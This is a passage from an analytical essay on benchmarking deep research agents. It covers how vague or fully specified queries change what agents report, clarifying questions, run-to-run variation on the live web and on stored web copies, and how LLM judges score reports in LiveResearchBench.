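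A language model reads each final report without knowing which version the agent received. It extracts the main recommendations and labels them as pointing to version P, version Q, both or neither. It does this twice, with the order of the versions swapped, and the label counts only if the two readings agree. P scores 1, Q scores −1, and both or neither scores 0. For each pair of reports, the separation is

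d = (s(r^P) − s(r^Q)) / 2,

where r^P and r^Q are the labels of the reports for the two users. A separation of 1 means that each report's advice points to its own user, and 0 means that the labels don't distinguish between the users. For search requests, Liu and colleagues first average the labels within each run and then compare the two averages.

Across 24 tasks and five model families, the average separation was 0.15 for search requests and 0.83 for final recommendations. In an earlier exploratory study, agents working for the two users looked into the same broad subproblem in 363 of 390 comparisons. This makes sense for the trip, since a man and a woman both need train times and visa rules but may need different advice on where to stay. An agent can therefore run similar searches for two readers and still give them different reports.

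The two numbers can't be compared directly, because one comes from averages over many requests and the other from a single label per report. The evaluator could compare only 62.7% of the 110 pairs of final reports. If the remaining pairs had no separation, the overall figure would be about 0.83 × 0.627 = 0.52, which is still substantial.

A greater weakness is that people checked so few items. Liu and colleagues print a table with 312 items per round of human evaluation, and the two main reviewers agreed on 192 of them. But they explain in the text that they calculated these figures by multiplying the results of a 13-item audit by 24. The reviewers agreed on 8 of the 13, and with so few items the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. Both reviewers confirmed the evaluator's label on all four items where it had given one. The 0.83 therefore depends mostly on the judgment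 of language models.

Liu and colleagues also selected only facts that could change which option suits the user best. Their result fits the rule that a query should name an audience when a different reader would need a different report, but it is weak evidence about readers in general. Because they swapped the fact instead of deleting it, we can't tell what the agents would have assumed about a traveler who didn't mention their sex.

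### Adding a profile to the task

PDR-Bench, the benchmark from which Liu and colleagues took their tasks, does include a condition without information about the user. Liang and colleagues gave agents the task alone, the task with records of the user's conversations and notes, or the task with an explicit profile. GPT-5 then wrote criteria for that user, gave each a weight, and scored the report on each from 0 to 10. Overall personalization and two of its four components changed as follows between the task alone and the task with a profile:

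| Agent | Overall | Content | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents | 6.17 → 6.78 | 5.42 → 6.44 | 6.90 → 7.13 |
| o3 Deep Research | 5.13 → 5.46 | 5.08 → 5.95 | 5.62 → 5.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 3.96 → 4.70 | 3.86 → 5.20 | 5.53 → 5.61 |

A profile mostly affected the reports' content and barely affected their presentation, which is another reason not to treat the audience as a matter of style. Conversation records helped two of the agents less than a profile did, and helped o3 Deep Research about as much.

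These gains are smaller than the judge's typical error. On reports for 15 queries, GPT-5's scores differed from human experts' scores by an average of 1.4 points, and its ranking of two reports matched theirs only 43% of the time. Averaging over many reports reduces random error but not a bias that affects all of them, such as giving credit whenever a report repeats details from the profile. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested personalized research with real users, who raised points that LLM judges struggle to capture.

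A profile is also more practical for benchmark writers than a personalized agent, because they can include it in a query to any agent. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) adapts the request to the user in this way and leaves the agent unchanged.

### Do models interpret a specified query alike?

No study of deep research agents appears to have measured directly whether specification makes different models interpret a query the same way. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could give a vague query and its complete version to many agents and have people label the interpretation behind each report. If a share pₖ of the agents chooses interpretation k, the chance that two agents drawn at random (with replacement) agree is

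A = Σₖ pₖ².

Suppose 60% of agents read a vague query as being about Europe, 30% about the United States and 10% about the world. Then A, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If 90% of agents agreed on one reading of the complete query and the other 10% shared a different one, A would rise to 0.82. Running each agent several times would show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to chance.

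The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured how often ordinary language models met a requirement under different prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 percentage points when the prompts left the requirement out, more than twice as high as when they stated it. After a model update, compliance fell by over 20% in 5.9% of cases with unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. So stating a requirement makes behavior more stable, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks without search.

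The same experiments also suggest that a query shouldn't specify everything. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, the share that the models met fell by up to 19%. Newer models probably cope better, but a query that specifies every detail may partly test how well an agent keeps track of instructions.

Requests to databases allow a cleaner test because a program can compare the results. For *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) wrote 204 sets of three requests that are identical except that two settle a choice in opposite ways and the third leaves it open. For example, "the average rental price per day" of two films could be the average of their daily prices, or their average price divided by their average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and the other costs $6 for six days, the first method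 gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50.

When the request made the intended interpretation clear, four models gave the right result in 80% to 98% of the sets. This is good evidence that clear wording can lead different models to the same interpretation. But the models often agreed without clear wording too. All four gave the average of the daily prices for the open film request. In 61 sets, benchmark writers have a usual convention, such as returning one row when several tie. Each model followed that convention in 76% to 91% of the cases where it chose one of the two interpretations.

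Even when models agree on how to interpret an ambiguous question, a benchmark can mark their valid answer wrong. Xu and colleagues checked 79 questions with two valid interpretations from BIRD, a widely used database benchmark. On 17 of them, all four models chose the interpretation that BIRD counts as wrong. When asked "Who is the tallest superhero?", for example, the models returned both heroes who tie for the greatest height, but BIRD accepts only one. Counting both interpretations as correct raised the models' accuracy on the 79 questions from 25% to 57%.

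This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that vague queries are unfair because models interpret them differently. Models can hide the ambiguity by all making the same default assumption, and then they all lose points if the benchmark writers meant something else. The ranking may stay the same, as it mostly did in UNDERSPEC-DR, while the scores misrepresent how good the agents are. However, a report involves many more choices than a database request, so models may share fewer defaults when writing one.

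Whether a model notices an ambiguity also depends on what it knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They distinguish W(x), the set of all correct answers to a question x, from the answers that a given model can produce:

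M(x) = {y ∈ W(x) : p(y | x) > 0},

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y (in practice, they ignore negligible probabilities). A model that knows only the 2016 film has one answer in M(x), so for that model there is nothing to clarify.

Tang and colleagues found that larger and more capable models generally knew more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all. The same vague query can therefore be a different problem for different models. The finding also suggests a limit to LiveResearchBench's use of two agents to find missing details, since the agents can only point out alternatives they know about or come across.

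### Asking before searching

An agent that notices a gap in a query could ask about it. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps by removing details such as the time, region or criteria from 518 queries based on searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The research agent WebDancer had first worked on each complete query once, and a language model had extracted the facts WebDancer found and weighted them from 1 to 3.

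In the test, a model saw only the vague query and asked one to three questions. A simulated user answered them using only what the complete query explicitly contained, and otherwise replied "unknown". Another model rewrote the vague query using these answers, and WebDancer researched the result. The score is the weighted share of the original facts that it recovered:

score = 100 × Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

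where wⱼ is the weight of fact j, and sⱼ is 1 if the new answer contains the whole fact, 0.5 if it lacks an important detail, and 0 otherwise.

Without any questions, the average score was 19.4. One question raised it to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on which model asked. Three questions raised it to between 26.2 and 28.3, with Baidu's own ERNIE model in first place.

It is hard to tell how much of the lost content this represents, because Huang and colleagues report no score for a second run of WebDancer on the complete query. Two runs on the same query would probably find different facts, so 100 isn't a realistic maximum. If the second run scored 40, the best result would have restored (28.3 − 19.4)/(40 − 19.4) = 43% of the loss. If it scored 80, the figure would be 15%.

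The size of the gain also depends on the judge. One question from GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points with ERNIE as the judge, 2.1 with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. The systems ranked in the same order in this check, so asking probably helps, but perhaps much less than the main results suggest.

Between 60% and 70% of single questions received the reply "unknown". Questions about the user's region received it most often, 75% to 87% of the time. A real person usually knows which city they live in, even if they didn't include it in the query, so the simulation makes these questions look less useful than they are. But a city the user never intended to mention may be irrelevant, and then asking about it wastes the user's time.

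*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents ask questions during the research as well as before it. It shortens the 100 queries from DeepResearch Bench by 10% to 90%, because the originals were often too detailed to leave much room for questions. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the same queries as often underspecified. Both may be right, since a query can run to hundreds of words without specifying the report's audience.

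Seven models each researched the shortened queries twice, once alone and once with up to five chances to ask questions. The score measures how closely a report matches the one that DeepResearch Bench pairs with the original query. Asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points on a 100-point scale. It improved the report in 74.4% of the 700 comparisons and made it worse in 19.9%.

The simulated user could see the target report when answering. Feng and colleagues told it to give only general guidance, and found little copied text and few answers with specific facts. But its advice still led agents toward the report used to score them. When two people answered the questions for ten tasks, the average gain was 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user on the same tasks. This suggests that most of the benefit is real, although ten tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

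Asking questions also changed the ranking. GPT-5.1 scored highest without questions (75.6) but came third with them (79.0), behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.9). More rounds of questions didn't always produce larger gains. Grok 4.1 Fast improved by 8.0 points with an average of 1.1 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 6.4 points with 3.4 rounds.

### Should benchmarks use vague queries?

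There is a good case for testing agents on vague queries, because people often write them and the agents in UNDERSPEC-DR usually proceeded without detecting that anything was missing. A benchmark with only complete queries can't reveal this weakness. It may also encourage developers to train agents that never ask clarifying questions, since a question earns no points when nobody can answer it.

But a single score for vague queries would mix research skill with the ability to work out what the user wants. The change of ranking in *IDRBench* suggests that these abilities are partly separate. A benchmark could measure both by giving each agent a complete and a vague version of the same query and reporting separate scores. The vague version would need a person or a simulated user who knows the missing details, and results would depend on how much that user reveals.

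Agents should also lose points for unnecessary questions. Otherwise, an agent could do well by asking about everything, which would be especially annoying in a product that people leave to work for twenty minutes. Xu and colleagues' sets of three requests are a useful model, because a system does well only if it raises a choice when the request leaves it open and doesn't raise it when the wording settles it.

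Agents have other options besides asking. Xu and colleagues built a method that decides whether a request is ambiguous and then answers each interpretation separately. It returned every interpretation for a larger share of ambiguous requests than a system that gives one answer, by 29 to 63 percentage points. It also needed fewer replies from the user than asking. This is less practical for deep research, because two full reports would take far more work than two database queries. An agent could instead do a few searches, briefly describe the main interpretations, and write the full report on the most likely one.

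To grade such a report fairly without a user who can reply, the benchmark would have to accept any reasonable interpretation that the report states openly. Graders would then need a separate checklist for each interpretation, adding to the many hours of human work that each query already takes. If there is only enough time to write one checklist per query, it is fairer to specify in the query whatever would change the report's content and to test vague requests in a separate set.

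## Repeating the same query on the live web and on a stored copy

An agent can write a different report each time it runs the same query, even if the query states everything that matters. A benchmark that runs each query only once may rank one agent above another by luck. Researchers can reduce this luck by repeating the runs or by having all agents search a stored copy of the web, but an old copy can't test whether an agent finds current information.

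### Four sources of variation

Suppose a researcher gives an agent LiveResearchBench's query on the US electric vehicle market on two Mondays in a row, and the score falls from 74 to 68. Any of these could explain the drop:

- the model's sampling, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may plan different searches
- the search engine, which may return other pages for the same search
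- the pages themselves, if a carmaker has published new sales figures or a site has started blocking automated visitors
- the LLM judge, which may grade the same report differently the second time

The first three can also amplify one another. A slightly different first search leads to different pages, and those pages suggest different later searches.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) name the wording of the task as another source of variation, since an ambiguous task can produce different behavior from one run to the next. They did not vary the wording. A direct test would be to run a complete query and a vague version of it ten times each, then compare how much the reports vary.

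### How quickly search results change

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, measured the search engine's contribution separately. They took 100 searches an agent had made and sent each to Google twice, either almost at the same time or about a week apart.

| | Almost together | A week apart |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with the same top result | 88% | 77% |
| Shared results in the top five | 4.20 | 3.34 |
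| Shared results in the top ten | 7.67 | 6.01 |
| Top-ten results at the same rank | 5.64 | 2.93 |

After a week, an average of four of the top ten results were different. But more than two were different even when the query was repeated almost immediately, so over half of the change did not come from new or edited pages. Running all the agents on the same afternoon would reduce this variation but not remove it.

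News doesn't explain the changes either, at least in the example that Shao and colleagues print. In a search about E. Howard Hunt, an American spy and novelist who died in 2007, the Goodreads page on his books moved from fourth place to second. Searches about this month's car sales would probably change faster. The figures come from only 100 searches on one search engine, so they are a rough guide to what other agents would encounter.

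### How much an agent varies by itself

The best measurements of variation in agents come from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). They ran each combination, 12 in all, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, which require fixing bugs in real software. Automated tests decide whether a fix works, so no LLM judge adds variation.

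The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. A developer who changed something between those two runs could easily have reported a 3.6-point improvement that was only luck. Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose the most likely word, but it did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can still change a word. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

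These results don't transfer directly to research reports. The standard deviation between runs was roughly 0.7 to 1.8 points with 500 programming tasks. With 100 tasks that varied as much, it would be √5 times larger, or about 1.6 to 4 points. But a report's score probably varies less than a programming task's, because a report can satisfy six checklist items instead of seven, while a programming task is either solved or not.

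Mustahsan and colleagues repeated questions with short answers, and included one deep research agent, OpenAI's o4-mini deep research. They calculated the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. An ICC of 1 would mean that the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given question. With eight runs per question, the agent's ICC was 0.62 on GAIA and 0.66 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents. More than a third of the variation in its results therefore came from inconsistency. The usual time limit in these experiments was 120 seconds, after which a run counted as wrong. If it also applied to this agent, some of the inconsistency may come from runs that finished just before or just after the limit.

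### Where the differences start

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tried to find where randomness arises inside an agent. To keep the search results as constant as possible, they used a search service designed to return the same results for the same search and completed all runs within 50 hours. Their agent answered 20 questions ten times each. They made one activity random at a time (writing searches, summarizing pages or drawing conclusions) and set the temperature to zero for the others.

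To compare two runs, they listed every finding that appeared in any run and represented each run as a vector x, with a 1 for each finding it contained and a 0 for each one it lacked. After scaling every vector to length 1, they calculated

variation = ½ · average of ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

over pairs of runs. It is 0 if the runs always contain the same findings and 1 if they never share any. Two runs with ten findings each, four of them in common, would score 0.6. Zhai and colleagues applied the same measure to citations. For answers, it equals the chance that two runs disagree.

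The table averages their results over the three activities at a temperature of 0.5:

| Step made random | Answers | Findings | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Randomness in the first step had the largest effect, presumably because the later steps depended on it. This gives query writers another reason to state the scope. An agent that has to guess the country or period will often do so at the start, when a different guess changes the results most.

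Zhai and colleagues also report that drawing conclusions contributes more variation than searching or summarizing, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they made all three steps random at the higher temperature of 1, summarizing contributed slightly more, and 20 questions are too few to settle such a close comparison.

An agent can become more consistent without becoming less accurate. In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues required summaries and conclusions to follow a fixed format, and limited the agent's early searches to those that several independent attempts agreed on. Average variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, while accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The drop of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about a third of the original variation, though they describe it as a 22% reduction.

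### What repeated runs do to a report

Research reports leave an agent many more choices than questions with short answers do. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same open-ended request about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026. They extracted the names in each report, such as companies, hacker groups and software products, and the addresses of the cited pages. For each pair of reports, they calculated the Jaccard similarity,

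J = (items in both reports) / (items in at least one report).

The median was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for citations. The typical report had 162 different names and 79 sources. Two reports of that size would share about 35 names, roughly a fifth of each report's names, but only about two sources.

The search engine can't explain most of this difference. Two nearly simultaneous Google searches in Shao and colleagues' test shared 7.67 of their top ten results, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.62. Google's agent probably made different searches each time and chose different pages from the results. Pykälä and Kaski could not observe these steps, so they could not separate differences in searching from differences in writing. They also counted two addresses for the same document as different sources, and they used language models to extract and merge the names, which they only spot-checked.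 Both choices could make the reports look less similar than they were.

Zhai and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with citations varying less than findings (0.44 against 0.76 on average). Their search service was more stable, and their agent cited only six or seven pages per run instead of 79. A name is also easier to repeat than a complete finding. The two results are therefore compatible, but no single figure can describe how consistent deep research agents are in general.

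Consistency also depended on the kind of thing being named. Governments and hacker groups recurred most often, while security products and attack techniques hardly recurred at all. Pykälä and Kaski suggest that agents choose governments and hacker groups from a short list of well-known names, but products and techniques from a very long one. If that is right, a query that defines a small set of things to cover should produce more stable reports. The electric vehicle query, which names four car brands, leaves the agent fewer choices than the art-history query, which requires artists from every period and region without naming any.

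Some features of a tool's reports do persist from one run to the next. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compares nine runs of one request for research articles across tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reports differed markedly each time, but ChatGPT and Claude cited only original research. Gemini included five to ten non-academic sources in every run, although the prompt allowed only research articles. One run per tool would have been enough to notice that difference, but not to compare which studies each tool tends to find.

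### Different reports, similar scores

Low overlap between reports is weak evidence that a benchmark's scores are unreliable, because two art histories can discuss different painters and still satisfy the same checklist item.

Scores for individual reports do vary, though. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with search tools twice on the 776 test questions from ResearchQA, the two scores for a question differed by 9.8 points on average. On 900 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, they differed by 17.1 points. These differences combine the effects of the model, the search engine and the judge.

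Most of the variation cancels out in an average over hundreds of questions. If the differences on ResearchQA roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, their standard deviation is about 9.8 × √(π/2) = 12.3 points. The average over all 776 questions would then typically change by 12.3/√776 = 0.44 points from run to run, and an average over 100 questions by 1.2 points.

Shao and colleagues also had the same judge grade one set of answers twice, and the averages changed by 0.25 points on ResearchQA and 0.16 on HealthBench. The judge could still have been less accurate on individual answers, because its errors would also cancel out in the averages. *RubricAtlas* (2026) evaluated 100 reports a second time, and the results imply that grading alone gives a single report's score a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. All the agents' scores also tended to fall in the second evaluation,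 by 1.8 points on average, possibly because it used shorter wording for some criteria. Averaging over more reports can't remove such a shift, so a new agent would be at a disadvantage if its scores were compared with older published ones.

When repeated grading gives similar scores, researchers can easily assume that repeated research would too. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text and images, evaluated all results three times, found only small differences, and concluded that chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between systems. But it appears to have repeated only the scoring, so the same systems could still have written better or worse reports if they had done the research again.

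*TaxoBench* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It tests whether models can find research papers and organize them into categories as experts do. When the papers were supplied, three runs of each model gave nearly identical results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points on one measure. The results varied more when the models had to find the papers themselves, but the strongest and weakest groups of models stayed the same. A few runs may therefore be enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, though telling two strong agents apart is much harder.

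### When a gap between two agents means something

Suppose two agents, A and B, each answer the same 100 queries once, and A's average is 0.8 points higher. For each query, let dᵢ be A's score minus B's. Comparing the agents query by query removes the effect of difficult queries that lower both scores. If the differences dᵢ have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is

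SE = 15 / √100 = 1.5 points.

The 95% interval for the true difference is then 0.8 ± 2.9 points, or −2.1 to 3.7. A could be clearly better, B could be somewhat better, or there could be no difference, so a gap of 0.8 points does not show which agent is better.

The 15-point standard deviation is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In Shao and colleagues' test, the differences between two runs of the same model imply standard deviations of about 12 points on ResearchQA and 21 on HealthBench. Two different agents would normally differ more. The top four systems on LiveResearchBench are within 1.4 points of one another. If their paired differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 queries can't determine their order.

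Repeating the runs helps less than one might expect. If each agent answers n queries T times, the variance of the average difference is

Var = σ_q²/n + σ_r²/(nT),

where σ_q² reflects real differences in which queries suit which agent, and σ_r² reflects variation between runs. Suppose each accounts for half of the original variance of 15² = 225. Five runs per query would reduce the standard error from 1.5 to √(1.125 + 0.225) = 1.16 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.06.

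More queries reduce both parts of the variance. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for typical values, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on ten questions. But new queries take a lot of work to write. Establishing a gap of 0.8 points with one run per query would take about (1.96 × 15/0.8)² ≈ 1,350 queries. At LiveResearchBench's 15 hours of human work per query, that is about 20,000 hours.

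Repeated runs are more useful for the narrower claim that A is better than B on these particular 100 queries. Only σ_r² matters for that claim, and eight runs per query would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points. That might be enough for a company choosing an agent for a fixed set of monthly reports, but determining which agent is better at research in general requires more queries.

### How stored collections work

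A frozen corpus removes two of the four sources of variation, the search engine and changes to the pages. *DeepResearchGym* offers two such collections, one of about 87 million popular English-language web pages from 2022 and one of more than 180 million pages from December 2024. An agent can search either collection through a program that always ranks pages the same way. When the agent opens a page, it receives the stored text, even if the live page has since changed or disappeared. Graders can check citations against the same text.

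DeepResearchGym tested agents on 1,000 queries, first with a commercial search service and then with a 2022 collection of stored web pages. It measured how many key points from relevant pages each report covered. Two open-source agents scored higher with the stored pages: GPT-Researcher rose from 60.6 to 64.7, and OpenDeepSearch from 32.9 to 42.8. The agents' ranking stayed mostly the same.

However, the test favored the stored pages. The queries came from Bing's logs, and the key points came from pages in the 2022 collection that Bing users had clicked on. A live search engine may have returned newer pages that were just as good but made different points. Average citation scores were similar in the two settings, but the scores on individual queries had little relation to each other. A stored collection can therefore be good enough to rank agents even if it doesn't predict how well an agent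 will cite sources for a particular user.

BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 of BrowseComp's short-answer questions with a fixed set of about 100,000 documents, including pages that people have confirmed support the answers and others that are likely to mislead. Researchers can keep the agent the same, change the search program, and see how much the results improve. This setup doesn't test whether the agent would find the right page among billions, because the collection is small and already contains that page.

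For *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) collected web pages for each of their 89 tasks. Their system, RetroSearch, gives agents these saved pages instead of the live web, and they found that agents performed about as well with it as they did online. Collecting pages for each task keeps them relevant without storing a large part of the web. But a new agent may run a search that nobody anticipated and need a page that wasn't saved. According to Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page, agents may take at most 50 actions per attempt. This limit also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable.

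*ScholarGym* covers a narrower field, with 2,536 queries and 570,000 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics. Each query has a known set of relevant papers, 2.3 on average. The same search always returns the same papers in the same order. The benchmark grades the papers a model finds and keeps, not a written report.

### The case against live search

ScholarGym argues that a score for a finished report mixes too many things. If a report is poor, the model may have planned bad searches, the search tool may have failed, or the model may have rejected good papers. The paper aims to identify which decision went wrong, which is easier if the search tool always behaves the same way. It also cites earlier work in which models failed to identify cited papers because of broken links and inconsistent search services, not because of poor reasoning.

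In their tests, Qwen3-30B scored 0.098 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when it submitted the original question as a single search. It scored 0.285 when it broke the question into smaller searches over five rounds. Since the papers and the search program stayed the same, better planning is a convincing explanation for the improvement.

The benchmark can also measure finding a paper separately from recognizing its value. Gemini 3 Pro found 95.8% of the relevant papers and kept 95.0%. A version of Qwen3-8B found 58.0% but kept only 45.8%, so it lost many relevant papers after finding them. A low score for a report on the live web wouldn't show whether the agent failed to find relevant papers or failed to recognize their value.

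Results can still vary between runs on a stored collection. ScholarGym sets the temperature to zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs still differ at that setting. Researchers still need repeated runs, although they may need fewer than on the live web.

### What a stored copy can't test

Wang and colleagues use the live web for LiveResearchBench because they want tasks that require current information. With a collection from 2022, you can't test whether an agent finds this year's car sales, notices that a law has changed, or prefers a new figure to an old one that appears on many more pages. DeepResearchGym acknowledges that its collections have limited coverage of new and time-sensitive subjects.

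Newer models may also have trained on the stored pages. Leaving pages with a benchmark's answers out of the stored collection helps prevent search-time contamination, but it can't remove answers a model has already learned.

Researchers also tend to choose queries that suit the collection. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026), a test in which agents have to obtain information from separate websites, reduced the 2022 pages to those from the 100 websites with the most documents. It then kept only the 331 DeepResearchGym queries whose supporting documents were on those sites. This is sensible, because an agent can't answer a question without evidence. But it leaves out queries for which the best source is a small website, and skill at searching may matter most for those.

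The products people are most likely to use are the hardest to test under controlled conditions, because most commercial agents come with their own search tools and can't use a stored collection instead. In DeepResearchGym's comparison, the systems from Perplexity and OpenAI have scores only for their own search. *A guide for llm assisted web research* reports testing 11 commercial tools only once per task on Deep Research Bench, and the benchmark's continuously updated version leaves them out.

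Using a recent stored copy partly solves the problem. FutureSearch, the company that developed Deep Research Bench, does this in its forecasting benchmark BTF-3. Agents research 2,386 questions about events whose outcomes are now known, using a frozen collection of web pages. The questions remain a fair test as long as neither the pages nor the model's training data reveal the outcomes. FutureSearch also publishes its scores with intervals. Its best agent scored 0.116 (lower is better), with an interval from 0.109 to 0.123.

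The same method could work for reports. Researchers could save a large set of pages about the electric vehicle market this month and test every agent on them before newer models have trained on them. The copy might stay useful for months, but not for years. Researchers still couldn't test commercial agents that can't use it.

### Making a live test repeatable

Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, but researchers can make it fair to all the agents and record enough for others to check it. They should send each query to all the agents at about the same time, in random order. If one agent runs in the first week and another in the second, they will probably see noticeably different search results, judging by Shao and colleagues' figures. The later agent may also find an important report published after the first agent's search.

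Each agent should then answer each query several times, and the researchers should publish the spread of the results as well as the average. This is affordable for many tests. Shao and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI's deep research agent at $1.80 per query on a set of science questions, so five runs of 100 queries would cost $900, far less than paying people to write the queries. Still, because of cost and slow responses, they ran most of the agents in one of their tests only three times, compared with ten for DR Tulu.

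To be able to check the results later, researchers need to save the searches, the search results and the text of each page the agent opened in every run, along with the time. Otherwise, a citation that was correct in March may look false in June because the page has changed. Commercial agents often show only the pages they cite, and Pykälä and Kaski had to follow redirect links to find even those addresses. For such agents, the best available option is to save the cited pages immediately.

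Researchers also need a rule for failed runs. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what a user would experience, but less sense when the researcher's own connection failed. *RubricAtlas* separately lists the reports its judge failed to score instead of giving them zero. Either rule can be fair if researchers choose it before the test and apply it to every agent.

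Evaluators should report a live score with its date, the versions of the agent and the judge, and the number of runs. They can't always rerun older agents alongside a new one. If a company has withdrawn an older version, a new judge can still grade its saved reports, but those reports can't show what the agent would have found on today's web.

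## Scoring reports when the correct content keeps changing

When 17 agents answer 100 queries on the live web, graders have 1,700 long reports to score and no answer key, because the right figures depend on the day of the test. For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues built a set of grading methods called DeepEval. Most of these methods check only what a judge can see in the report, so they work on any date but can also give a high score to a report with outdated figures.

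### How DeepEval scores a report

Wang and colleagues first tried asking an LLM judge for one overall rating. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judges matched people less than 60% of the time, and Wang and colleagues' ICLR slides put the figure below 50% for a scale from 1 to 5. The judges tended to decide early on that a report was good and then overlook its errors. DeepEval therefore gives them a narrower job for each of six criteria:

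| Criterion | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers the query's own checklist | Share of items met |
| Presentation | Answers ten questions, the same for every query | Share of items met |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions within the report | Score that falls with each pair of errors |
| Citation association | Lists claims with a missing or mismatched citation | Score that falls with each pair of errors |
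| Depth of analysis | Compares the report with one by Open Deep Research | Share of comparisons won |
| Citation accuracy | Opens the cited pages | Number of errors |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the first five criteria separately, and Wang and colleagues average the results.

If one judge finds that a report satisfies six of the electric vehicle query's eight checklist items, the report gets a coverage score of 75 from that judge. If the other judge accepts seven, which scores 87.5, the final score is the average, 81.25. An item counts only if the report delivers everything in it, so a report gets no credit for giving the market shares of three of the four car brands, or for stating that the information is unavailable.

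Six of the ten presentation questions are about references, such as whether every entry in the reference list has a matching citation in the text. Another of the ten is whether all figures and tables are complete, and a report without any passes automatically. An agent that ignores the electric vehicle query's request for tables or charts therefore loses nothing on presentation, and it loses nothing on coverage either.

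For consistency and citation association, the judge lists every error it can find, and the count determines the score. A report with no errors scores 100, one or two errors give 90, three or four give 80, and so on down to 10 for 18 or more. The scoring ignores report length. Suppose a long report makes 200 factual claims and leaves 14 uncited, while a short one makes 20 and leaves six uncited. The long report scores 30 even though it cites 93% of its claims, while the short one scores 70 with 70% cited. Wang and colleagues suggest that one of Perplexity's systems did well on consistency partly because its reports were short.

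To measure depth, the judge gives each of two reports up to five points on five aspects, such as how well they explain causes and weigh limitations. A report wins if its total is more than one point higher. The judge repeats the comparison with the reports in the opposite order, and ties don't count.

To check citations, an agent with web access tests whether each cited page opens, is on the right topic, and supports the claims that cite it. The agent groups claims by page so that it opens each page only once.

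### How often the judges agree with people

Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on every criterion:

| Criterion | Sample | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 72 checklist items | 100% |
| Presentation | 300 checklist items | 98.3% |
| Depth | 40 comparisons on which candidate judges had disagreed | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Size not given | 87.1% |
| Citation association | 128 errors found by the judges | 85.9% |
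| Consistency | 128 errors found by the judges | 82.0% |

The highest agreement figures are probably inflated. For coverage and presentation, an expert first answered each item alone, then read the judges' decisions and reasons, and finally said which judge they preferred. The reported agreement comes from this last step, when the judges' reasons could have changed the expert's mind. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the expert's first answers matched the judges'.

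They also count agreement with either judge as a success. When the judges disagree on a yes-or-no item, one of them always matches the expert. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 10.6% of coverage items. The report gets half credit for such an item, though the expert would have given full credit or none. On presentation items, the expert agreed with Gemini 95.0% of the time and with GPT-5 85.0% of the time. Since the score averages the two judges, 90% is a better estimate of its accuracy than 98.3%.

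For consistency and citation association, the experts checked only the errors that the judges had found, so they couldn't catch errors the judges missed. If a report has 30 uncited claims and the judge finds only ten of them, agreement is 100%, but the report scores 50 instead of 10. Wang and colleagues argue that agreement on the final scores must be higher than 82%, because small differences in the error count often don't change the score. That is true of short lists of errors, but with ten reported errors, two false alarms are enough to change the score from 60 to 50.

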